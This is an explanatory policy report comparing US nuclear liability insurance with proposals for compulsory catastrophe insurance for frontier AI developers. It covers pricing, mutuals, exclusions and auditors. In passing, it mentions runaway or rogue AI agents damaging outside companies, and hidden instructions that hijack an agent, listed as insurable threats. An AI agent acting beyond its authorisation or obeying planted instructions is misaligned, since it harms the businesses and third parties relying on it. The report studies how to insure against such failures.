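The only serious American accident to test the Act was at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where one of the plant's reactors partly melted down in March 1979. ANI's predecessor opened a claims office within 24 hours after the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced families money for food and lodging and asked them to return what they did not spend. Some did, returning a total of several thousand dollars. The insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

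The last lawsuit over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. The NRC did not declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver of defenses never applied.

The quick payments to evacuees are good evidence that insurance can get money to victims faster than a lawsuit. But $71 million was well within the primary policy's limit. The second layer is supposed to supply more than nine-tenths of the money after a catastrophe, but no American accident has reached it, so nobody knows how smoothly reactor owners would pay.

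Smaller claims have been expensive to resolve. From 1957 to 2018, insurers handled 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million. About $371 million of that went to expenses, mostly for investigating and defending claims, so insurers spent almost $2.50 on expenses for every dollar they paid to claimants. ANI attributes much of this to class actions that courts found had no legal basis. This is plausible, though ANI was on the other side of those cases. Legal expenses come out of the same policy limit as compensation, so they can reduce what is left for victims.

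### How insurers and operators police each other

ANI calculates a reactor's premium from its type, size, location, containment building and operating history. It compares each reactor's radiation releases and regulatory record with those of other reactors, and gives a discount or adds a charge accordingly. Size and location, which an operator can't change by being more careful, usually affect the premium most because a large reactor near a city could do more damage.

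The amounts are also small. A 20% surcharge on a $1.1 million annual premium is $220,000, while a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a year. ANI also puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and refunds part of it after ten years, depending on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. A careful operator therefore gains a little if the other operators are careful too, but not enough to pay for any serious safety measure.

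Inspections probably matter more than prices. According to *Engineering for Safety*, by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the insurer's engineers visit plants to gather rating information and recommend ways to make losses less likely and less severe. They also review designs before construction. Willis Towers Watson's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview with an ANI engineer, introduces this work as something that "quietly determines whether projects move forward". The interviewer works for an insurance broker and has reason to stress the work's importance, but an operator that needs ANI's policy to keep its license can't easily ignore ANI's engineers.

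Still, ANI loses the same $500 million whether an accident does $500 million or $50 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason of its own to prefer precautions that would only reduce damage beyond $500 million. Routine claims can also draw its attention. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* describes claims over workers' everyday exposure as an increasingly realistic source of losses, and inspections as a way to protect the pool's assets.

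The reactor owners have stronger reasons to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. They also own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders) that covers damage to the plants themselves. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this property cover at each site so that the owner can afford to clean up after an accident, and NEIL is the only company that provides it.

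Trout points out that NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. An operator that left INPO could therefore lose its property insurance, which the NRC requires. This gives INPO much more power than an ordinary trade association. In one case Trout cites, a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

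Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) also have money at stake in each other's safety. After large losses, NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, according to the rating agency AM Best. To ensure that members can pay, it requires them to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral. NEIL also reinsured 27% of the liability policies of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) in 2019. A reactor owner could therefore pay for another company's accident through NEIL as well as through its own retrospective premium.

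Wolak and Taylor compare how the nuclear and financial industries manage risk, and they credit INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives with part of the nuclear industry's relative success. INPO's contribution is difficult to separate from the NRC's because both organizations expanded after 1979 and inspect the same plants. The threat of harsher regulation also gave operators a reason to cooperate with INPO.

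### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get a dependable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Economists estimate the subsidy by multiplying the yearly probability of each possible accident by the part of its cost above the cap, then adding the results.

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) inferred the chances of large accidents from the premiums insurers charged for smaller amounts of cover, and estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the limit set in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error in that calculation, which reduced the estimate to about $2.3 million. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) estimated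 the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

If every accident above the limit left $100 billion unpaid, the subsidy estimates would correspond to the following accident rates for today's 95 reactors.

| Estimate | Per reactor per year | All 95 reactors per year | Implied rate of such accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $22 million | $2.1 billion | One in 48 years |
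| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million | $220 million | One in about 460 years |
| Congressional Budget Office | $0.6 million | $57 million | One in about 1,750 years |

The comparison is rough, because the estimates use prices from different years and the limit has risen since, but it makes the highest estimate look doubtful. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% chance of reactor core damage over ten years, apparently for the whole American fleet, or about one case in 200 years. A catastrophic release would normally require core damage, and Three Mile Island showed that core damage does not always cause one. If the rate of core damage is even roughly right, the highest estimate's rate of one $100 billion accident every 48 years is far too high.

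Choosing between the two lower figures is harder, because no claims record can show whether an accident happens every 460 years or every 1,750. Economists also disagree about what counts as a subsidy. Horst, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, tried to correct both the definition and the size of the subsidy in earlier work. The government would probably help victims of a nuclear disaster even without a cap, as it does after hurricanes, so Cohen (1979) analyzed the Act as a form of federal disaster relief. On that view, only the extra public spending that the cap causes is a subsidy to the industry.

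### Whether the cap weakens care

A liability cap could have a large effect on safety even if the average subsidy is small. The usual objection to a cap is that it creates moral hazard. Trout replies that companies could not pay for the largest losses even without one. An operator worth $5 billion could pay only $5 billion of a $100 billion judgment, while a $16 billion cap backed by compulsory coverage gives victims more than three times as much.

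This argument is convincing for compensation but less so for deterrence, because the operator does not pay the $16 billion itself. Insurers pay the first $500 million and all the reactor owners share the rest. An operator with one reactor owes at most $165.9 million, about 1% of the total. Without the scheme, the same company could have lost its entire $5 billion. Pooling the loss among 95 reactors reduces the amount the operator itself could have to pay victims far more than the cap does.

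Two things partly offset the weaker safety incentive that comes with limited liability. First, a severe accident ruins the operator's own plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims and expenses. Much of that loss can be insured, but the owner also loses years of electricity sales. Second, the other owners would pay for most of a catastrophe, so they have a reason to support INPO's inspections. The scheme replaces some of the operator's fear of liability with supervision, so its effect on safety depends on how good the supervision is.

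### Trout's version for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal would apply most of this arrangement to frontier developers. It covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, how the model failed, the kind of threat (such as a biological or nuclear weapon) or the people and infrastructure affected. Developers would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for these events and would have to carry insurance.

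Under strict liability, the developer could still argue that victims wrongfully caused the harm themselves or failed to limit their losses. Trout defends strict liability by arguing that developers can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than anyone else, especially as models act more independently and users understand less about how the models work.

Under exclusive liability, victims could recover only from the developer, and not from a business that used the model or a company that supplied its chips. There would be less to litigate, and insurers would not face claims under many policies for the same accident. Exclusive liability goes further than Price-Anderson, which leaves suppliers legally liable but covers what they owe. Trout would also place the burden on the developer, which designs the model, whereas nuclear law makes the company that runs the reactor pay and protects the company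 that designed it.

The difference is slight for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can watch for misuse and shut the model down, but it is important for a model that anyone can download. Suppose a hospital network removes such a model's safeguards and connects it to equipment that controls patients' medication. If hundreds of patients die, exclusive liability would make the developer pay for a decision it could not have prevented, and would spare the hospital network. A sensible law would probably need an exception for users who disable safeguards, although every exception brings back some of the litigation that exclusivity is meant to avoid.

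The limit would be well above what the developer could pay from its own funds. Trout argues that without a limit, premiums would be prohibitive and would discourage a technology that could benefit many people who never pay for it. Trout also doubts that a limit much higher than, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would more likely scale back. That is a guess about how developers behave, and if a model is dangerous enough, scaling back might be what society needs.

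Compulsory insurance is meant to counter developers' optimism and inability to pay, and it also prevents adverse selection. If insurance is voluntary, developers that know they are risky are the most eager to buy it, which raises premiums and drives away safer developers. A requirement keeps both groups insured and spreads the losses more widely.

Trout expects insurers to do much of what ANI and INPO do, including modeling how accidents could happen, monitoring developers, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. Insurers in ordinary markets often avoid this work because competitors can use their research for free and customers can leave for a company with less strict conditions. Trout thinks AI catastrophes are so large that insurers would have to form a single pool, as they did for reactors. With one seller and compulsory insurance, neither problem would arise.

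A monopoly could also overcharge or become complacent, so Trout suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer. He proposes insurance as an addition to safety regulation, not a replacement, and would leave losses that no insurer will accept to a government backstop.

### How well the analogy holds

In 1957 Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents because companies said they would not build reactors without a cap. Frontier AI developers already build and sell powerful models while facing uncapped liability in most of the United States, so the industry does not need a cap to exist. A cap would be justified only if it made insurance available or persuaded developers to accept strict liability and inspections that they would otherwise resist.

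The number of operators also matters. Price-Anderson can raise $15 billion by charging 95 reactors $158 million each. If six frontier developers had to raise the same sum in a retrospective pool, each would owe $2.5 billion. The richest could afford it, but one bankruptcy would remove a sixth of the money. Supervision is easier in a small group because each member can watch the others closely. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and a safety inspection could reveal methods they want to keep secret. Electric utilities lost little by sharing safety lessons because they long served separate regions.

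Nuclear insurers have been able to learn about reactor risks gradually. American reactors run on initial 40-year licenses, often with 20-year extensions, and all the large ones use ordinary water for cooling. An engineer who inspects one learns something about many others and can return to the same reactor for decades. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models within months, and a new model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not, so a year without accidents is much weaker evidence about the next year's risk for an AI developer than for a reactor.

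The nuclear industry may soon face a milder version of this problem. In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and developers plan others that use gas or molten salt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). ANI will have to assess these designs with little operating history to go on. How it assesses them could be more useful to AI insurers than its experience with the existing fleet.

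A reactor also stays in one place, so ANI can count the people and buildings near each of the 54 US reactor sites. This is why location affects the premium so much. A model can serve users worldwide from several data centers, and a thief who copies it can run it in a location unknown to the developer. An inspector can visit the developer's offices and examine its security, but an insurer can't estimate the potential damage by surveying the area around those offices.

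Nobody may build or operate a commercial power reactor in the United States without a license from the NRC. The license requirement makes the insurance compulsory in practice, and the NRC's rules and inspections play a large part in preventing accidents. American frontier developers need no comparable license. A law could still require them to have insurance, for instance by fining those that do not. But insurers would then have to work without an equivalent of the NRC, and the nuclear record can't show how well they would manage.

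The comparison between nuclear power and AI is least one-sided when it comes to measuring damage. Instruments can detect a release of radiation and map where it went, while a model's contribution to a cyberattack or a weapon may leave no physical trace. But nuclear claims are not simple either, and in the past decade people have claimed for illnesses they blame on exposure in the 1960s. An AI developer's logs could sometimes show exactly what its model did and when, which would make an attack by that model easier to trace than the cause of a cancer. The logs would be little help if somebody was running a stolen or downloaded copy of the model.

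## How compulsory insurance for frontier developers would work

Requiring frontier developers to carry insurance could have a large effect or almost none, depending on how lawmakers wrote the requirement. In December 2025, Trout described two versions, warning against one and recommending the other. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance company that could gain customers from a mandate but did not fund the research.

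One difference between the two versions is whether they allow captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few leading developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
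| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for the listed risks |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell | Any insurer, including a captive | Highly rated insurers, no captives |
| Expected supply | Several competing insurers | None on the ordinary market |

Trout expects insurers to supply the broad version easily. Several that specialize in unusual risks would compete for the business, and many would keep prices low to win customers and collect claims data. They would exclude catastrophes if they could. Even if the law forbade that, an insurer that sold a $100 million policy would have little reason to study a $10 billion accident. One insurance insider told Trout that the work of studying such accidents might land on "someone's already crowded desk" or, at best, go to a working group.

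Trout concludes that the broad mandate would do little, if anything, to improve welfare. That seems to underestimate the benefit of requiring small companies to insure. If a start-up with $20 million in assets caused $90 million of harm, a $100 million policy could pay its victims in full. But insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most kinds of AI accident seen so far, so the mandate would mainly help victims of firms that now have no such policy.

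### Who has to buy, and against what

A narrow mandate would need to define a leading developer, and it could use the FRONTIER Act's size categories. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue. A "very large" developer has spent at least $10 billion and has more than $5 billion in revenue.

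Trout's recommended mandate best fits developers in the very large category, but these companies are also the most able to pay for an accident. A developer with $3 billion of spending and $200 million of revenue would be exempt, although a $2 billion judgment could easily bankrupt it. This gap would matter to victims, but it does little to weaken Trout's argument, which is mainly about countering overconfidence and the race for market share at the leading companies. Trout suggests that if smaller developers also had to buy insurance, the required limit could rise with a developer's activity.

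Ordinary liability policies would not satisfy the narrow mandate. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The law would therefore list threats that insurers could not exclude. Trout's examples are infrastructure failure, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and large-scale failures caused by the widespread use of AI agents. The list does not include war, so if a foreign government stole a model and used it to attack a power grid, the insurer might refuse to pay because the attack was an act of war. Lawmakers would need to decide in advance whether insurers must cover such an attack.

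Lawmakers would also have to decide how large a harm must be before the policy applies. If it applied only above $1 billion of damage, an accident costing $700 million would fall on the developer's ordinary policies, whose limits are probably far lower. Covering harm of any size from the listed threats would close this gap.

A required limit of $2 billion can also provide less than $2 billion for a single accident. Policies commonly set a much lower limit for each claim than for the whole year, and insurers may count many lawsuits over one mistake as a single claim. In Trout's example, a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits under a policy with a $5 million limit per claim, and the insurer owes at most $5 million for all 50. Legal costs can use up part of the limit too, as they do in nuclear insurance. A mandate should therefore require the full sum to be available for one accident, with legal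 costs covered in addition to that sum.

Pricing would also depend on liability rules. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a comment on a state report about frontier models, warns that premiums would stop tracking risk if developers were not liable for the harm they cause.

### What the policy would cost

Trout's price estimates come from conversations with insurers. If the required limit were no more than a few hundred million dollars, a few major insurers might offer the catastrophe policy for roughly 6% to 10% of the limit per year. Much above $500 million, Trout expects the supply to fail. A $500 million policy would therefore be near the edge of what developers could buy, and would cost:

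6% × $500 million = $30 million a year

10% × $500 million = $50 million a year

This is very expensive by the standards of other insurance.

| Type of cover | Yearly price as a share of the limit | Price of $500 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability, single-reactor site | About 0.2% | About $1.1 million |
| Typical cyber policy | 0.05% to 0.5% | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Mistakes by technology companies | 0.3% to 3% | $1.5 million to $15 million |
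| AI catastrophe policy | 6% to 10% | $30 million to $50 million |

According to Trout, insurers typically aim to spend 40% to 60% of their premiums on claims. If every claim used up the whole policy limit, a premium of 6% to 10% of that limit would correspond to a 2.4% to 6% chance of a claim each year, or one claim every 17 to 42 years. These figures probably overstate how likely insurers think an accident is, because insurers charge extra for risks they do not understand.

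At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer that had just entered the FRONTIER Act's very large category would spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so three years of premiums at the higher rate would add at most 6% to its spending. The same premiums would add 60% for a developer that had spent only $1 billion, so a single limit for all developers would not work.

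Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explained in AI Frontiers in July 2026 how insurers could set premiums before they have any record of losses. They would consider how much computing power a developer used to train its models, how the models performed in capability and safety tests, and how widely customers used them. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, so letting outsiders examine a model would be the fastest way to lower its premium. Weil would also have developers bear part of each loss to preserve their incentive to be careful.

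The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* points out that careful developers subsidize careless ones if the insurer can't tell them apart.

### Captives, mutuals and compulsory pools

Many large corporations own captive insurers, often to meet legal insurance requirements such as those for workers' compensation. A captive has low overheads, avoids an outside insurer's markup and lets its parent keep sensitive information private. Trout expects that if the law allowed captives, the largest AI companies would use them, leaving other developers without a workable insurance market.

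A captive with $2 billion of real assets could still pay victims. The parent would also still have a reason to be careful, because it would lose its own money in an accident, much as it would under a capital rule. But no outsider would check the founders' optimism. Trout adds that a captive does not need to attract other customers, so it has little reason to protect its credit rating and could take on too much risk if its parent wanted it to.

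Without captives, the narrow mandate would require developers to buy $2 billion of cover in a market that probably offers not much more than $500 million. To keep the mandate from becoming a ban, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, like the one reactor owners have, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they refused. In such an association, insurers together cover a risk that the ordinary market has rejected. Insurers need regulators' approval to form one, and a law can force them to take part.

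Developers would have good reasons to prefer the mutual. It would return surplus premiums to them, while Trout expects an association to charge substantially more. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members and fund safety research that all of them could use. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies may break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, so they need an intermediary. A mutual could fill that role.

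Raising the money would be harder. Suppose six developers formed a mutual and each paid 8% of a $2 billion limit, or $160 million, every year. The mutual would collect $960 million a year, so one full claim in its first year would cost more than twice its income. To have $2 billion available from the start, each member would need to contribute about $333 million. The mutual could instead buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or demand extra payments after a loss, as the nuclear industry's mutual can.

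Trout would also accept only insurers with a strong credit rating, for example an A or better from AM Best. The requirement would help the insurer resist pressure from AI companies to charge too little. But a new mutual with six members, all exposed to similar risks, might struggle to earn that rating, so lawmakers might have to give it time to qualify.

Forcing insurers into an association would be a drastic step. Trout compares it to the creation of American Nuclear Insurers, but nuclear insurers formed that pool largely on their own initiative, and the government covered larger losses. If an AI association charged too little, its members would have to pass the loss on to their shareholders or to customers who bought unrelated insurance.

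Either arrangement would probably leave one insurer covering every leading developer. Trout welcomes this for the sake of safety research, but warns that under negligence rules the insurer can reduce claims by keeping industry standards low, because courts often start from an industry's normal practice. Strict liability removes this incentive, because the insurer pays even when a developer met the standard.

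A compulsory insurer could also save money by lobbying for weaker liability rules. Trout responds to this concern by citing a study that found insurers had surprisingly little influence on the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. This is only slightly reassuring about a mutual, because its owners would be AI companies with their own lobbyists.

### New models and released weights

Frontier developers change their models too often for a fixed multiyear policy. Weil proposes insuring the developer rather than each model, and renewing the policy every year. The insurer could adjust the premium afterward if the developer's activities changed. Workers' compensation insurers already do this by basing the premium on estimated payroll and correcting it at the end of the year.

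Weil lists changes that would require a new assessment before the year was over: a new frontier training run, capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated, and a decision to release a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy of it). The existing policy would still cover small updates.

The insurer should begin assessing a training run before it starts, because a model can cause harm during internal testing, as the Hugging Face breach showed. But nobody can know at that point exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so the insurer would need to reassess the model once it can be tested. Some abilities may become apparent only after release. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gives verifiers seven days to report that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier finding, and an insurance law could give developers a similar deadline for telling their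 insurer.

Releasing weights is the hardest change to insure, because the developer can't take them back. Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, a developer would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from released weights for five years, and victims would have six years after discovering their injury to sue. A developer that released weights in January 2027 could face a lawsuit in late 2037 over an attack in late 2031.

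A one-year policy bought in 2027 would probably not cover that lawsuit. Some liability policies cover accidents that happen during the year, whenever the victims sue. Others cover only claims that victims make during the year or an agreed extension. The developer would have to keep renewing either type, and if it went bankrupt in 2029, the victims of the 2031 attack might have no policy to claim on. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to prepay for five years of cover before release. At Trout's rates, five years of $500 million cover would cost $150 million to $250 million, which would strongly discourage developers from releasing the weights of a risky model.

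### When an insurer refuses

Insurers can also withdraw cover they have already sold. On March 5, 2026, during the war with Iran, they withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz, and according to CSIS, the financial risk became too high for shipowners to use the strait.

The effect of compulsory insurance on AI developers would depend on the penalty for operating without it. A fine of $1 million a day, the maximum in several parts of the FRONTIER Act, would come to $365 million a year. That is more than the likely premium for a $2 billion policy, so a developer that could buy insurance would do so. But a rich developer that no insurer would accept might pay the fine and keep operating. A stricter law would require a license that lapsed when the insurance did.

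Weil thinks the system is working if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices. Trout says that stopping all AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. Both can be right, depending on how many developers are refused. If an insurer accepts five developers and rejects a sixth, the refusal probably reflects something about that developer, whereas insurers that reject all six may only be unwilling to cover a new kind of risk.

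With a single insurer, a rejected developer could not apply elsewhere. If that insurer were a mutual, it would also be owned by the developer's competitors, who might benefit from keeping the developer out. The developer would need a right to appeal to a regulator. Lawmakers could instead require the insurer to accept everyone, but then a reckless developer could continue for as long as it could afford the premiums.

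If an insurer cancels a policy during the year, the developer can pause a training run at once, but shutting down a model that hospitals and utilities rely on could itself cause harm. A sensible mandate would keep the old policy in force for a notice period while the developer fixed the problem, found another insurer or shut down safely. Victims should also be compensated even if the developer lied to its insurer. The law could require the insurer to pay them first and then recover the money from the developer.

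### Insurers or hired auditors

Weil offers compulsory insurance as an alternative to the licensed private auditors in the FRONTIER Act and similar proposals. Weil fears that auditors whom developers choose and pay would compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when securities issuers could shop for a favorable rating. The government could revoke a lenient auditor's license, but it would need the expertise to recognize bad technical judgments. If it had that expertise, it would have less need for private auditors.

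An insurer has a direct incentive to judge risk accurately because it loses money when it underestimates it. This incentive lasts for the policy's whole term, so the insurer can keep monitoring the developer and make continued cover conditional on fixing problems. The government would only have to set the required coverage limit and make sure the insurer stayed solvent, which it could do without judging whether a model is safe.

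Supporters of private auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894. Weil answers that fire insurers backed it in its early decades because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but a faulty product would usually hurt their own customers, who therefore demand honest testing. Outsiders harmed by an AI model have no such influence over its developer.

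Ball has the best answer to the charge that private auditors would be lenient. Ball's plan would shield developers from lawsuits over users' misuse if a private body certified them. If the government revoked that body's license for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose this protection, so careful developers would have reason to avoid a lenient auditor. Ball also suggests making auditors' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them can come from the industry. The threat of revocation would be weaker if one auditor certified most of the industry, because the government might hesitate to punish all those developers for the auditor's mistakes. The FRONTIER Act offers developers no such shield, so they would have less to lose by choosing a lenient auditor.

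Weil's criticism applies to some auditing plans more than others. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors and employs Ball as a fellow, criticizes an OpenAI proposal that would let developers hire their own auditor without the protections of a government license. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* emphasizes that under the FRONTIER Act, the government would also decide how much risk is acceptable. This is an advantage over insurance, because an insurer can agree to cover a dangerous model if the premium is high enough, while an honest auditor would have to report that the model failed.

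Auditors can also consider the whole of a possible catastrophe, while an insurer has no financial stake in damage beyond the policy limit. Weil accepts this and would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep government oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. The same precautions, such as better security against theft and tighter containment during testing, often reduce both small and large accidents.

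Insurance and auditing could work together. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers lack a trusted independent source of information about catastrophic risk, and that auditors could provide that information. Weil would let insurers hire outside evaluators, who would answer to a company that loses money if their evaluations are wrong. Weil thinks adding an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act would take only an amendment.

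The weakest part of Weil's case is its reliance on competition. Weil expects insurers that charge too much to lose customers and insurers that charge too little to lose money on claims. But Trout expects competing insurers to undercharge at first to gain market share, and if catastrophes are rare, they could do so for years before a claim exposed the mistake. With coverage limits of $2 billion, Trout's plan would leave only one insurer, so developers could not switch to another. If that insurer were a mutual, the developers would own the organization that inspected them, and honest inspections would depend on each member's fear of paying for the others' accidents.

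## Whether insurers can price AI risk and reduce it

The case for compulsory insurance assumes that insurers can judge how dangerous a developer is and will press it to be safer. But in 2026, many American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, while a few specialists sold small amounts of AI coverage.

### Exclusions and silent cover

Businesses commonly carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays if their work or products injure people or damage property. Many American insurers assemble these policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 1, 2026, ISO has offered three optional forms that remove cover for harm arising out of generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of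 them.

| Form | Cover it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part of a policy that covers products and finished work |

Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a business could then lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

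More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and by April 2026 state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of insurers' requests. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use the one it filed for. In July, a lawyer who handles coverage disputes told Jergler that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply the exclusions at renewal. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November they were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies.

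*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most policies still do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and nobody knows what it covers until a court decides. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favor, but in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

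Cyber insurers have spent years defining a hack, but AI agents make the old wording harder to apply. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) describes how insurers are revising their policies to deal with agents. For example, a policy that covers the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, may not cover damage by a company's own runaway agent. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for agents. These exclusions are another reason for a mandate to name the harms that insurers must cover.

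CSIS sees the exclusions as a break with history. Fire insurers told building owners what they had to do to get cover, and their rules became the basis of modern fire codes. An insurer that excludes AI gives its customers no such instructions. CSIS fears that businesses will avoid AI if they cannot insure it. It recommends licensed private auditors, who could show insurers how a customer uses AI. Fathom, which promotes such auditors, sponsored the research.

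Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that such worries were exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies were already paying some AI claims and a dedicated market would develop as it had for cyberattacks. CSIS answers that the cyber market took about 20 years to develop. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, also thinks broad exclusions would cause confusion, and said in October that claims had been very limited so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers are paid to find cover for clients, so Doyle has reason to resist exclusions. But if he is right that claims are few, insurers are reacting mainly out of fear of future losses.

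### What insurers do cover

The oldest AI insurance product is Munich Re's aiSure, launched in 2018. It pays if a model is less accurate than the insurer and customer agreed it should be. Newer firms offer broader liability cover but in small amounts. Armilla sells policies of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, sells policies of up to $50 million.

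*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps this market as of May 2026. It lists 55 threats, such as chatbots that invent facts, hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and fraud using fake video. Most come from security researchers' catalogs. The paper checks each threat against 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six ordinary kinds of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently coded all 1,430 combinations from public documents, using language models to help find sources, and then discussed their disagreements. They found no public position for 969 combinations. The other 461 divided as follows.

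| Public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The first row probably overstates how many threats insurers cover. More than half of the 26 items were AI products, which made a high count likely. The coders also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, without seeing the contract, so the paper treats its figure as an upper bound. They were cautious about exclusions, counting only three of the 55 threats as excluded by the Verisk forms, although a literal reading would exclude many more.

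A table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, is much bleaker. It compares 14 AI risks with eight ordinary kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS reproduces this table but says that most current policies are generally understood to cover AI. Both can be true if many of the 90 exclusions are for risks that the type of insurance would not cover even without AI, such as patent disputes under employment insurance.

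Insurance coverage seems to bear little relation to which AI problems are most common. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the researchers found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers may favor covering drift because it is easy to measure against a target in a contract.

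The study sorts the threats into four tiers: those that insurers expressly cover, those left to silent cover, those they exclude, and a few that fit poorly with any private insurance. The most important of these few is a fault in one widely used model that causes losses at thousands of businesses at once. A single policy might pay one customer's share, but no product in the study covered the combined loss.

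### The developers' own cover

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). OpenAI's cover would pay at most a fifth of a bill that size.

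In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what the insurance market can cover. It also discloses uncapped promises to compensate other parties and the rising cost of insurance for its directors and officers. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company concedes its current policies may not give "sufficient coverage" for harm on that scale. Companies list even remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. It is still good evidence that the company could not buy enough insurance for one.

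Both companies have reportedly explored captive insurers. They also limit their exposure by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although AI companies usually make an exception for copyright claims. These caps do not bind anyone outside the contract, so an outside company attacked by a runaway model could sue for its whole loss, the kind of claim the developers' insurance is least likely to cover in full.

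### Pricing without a loss history

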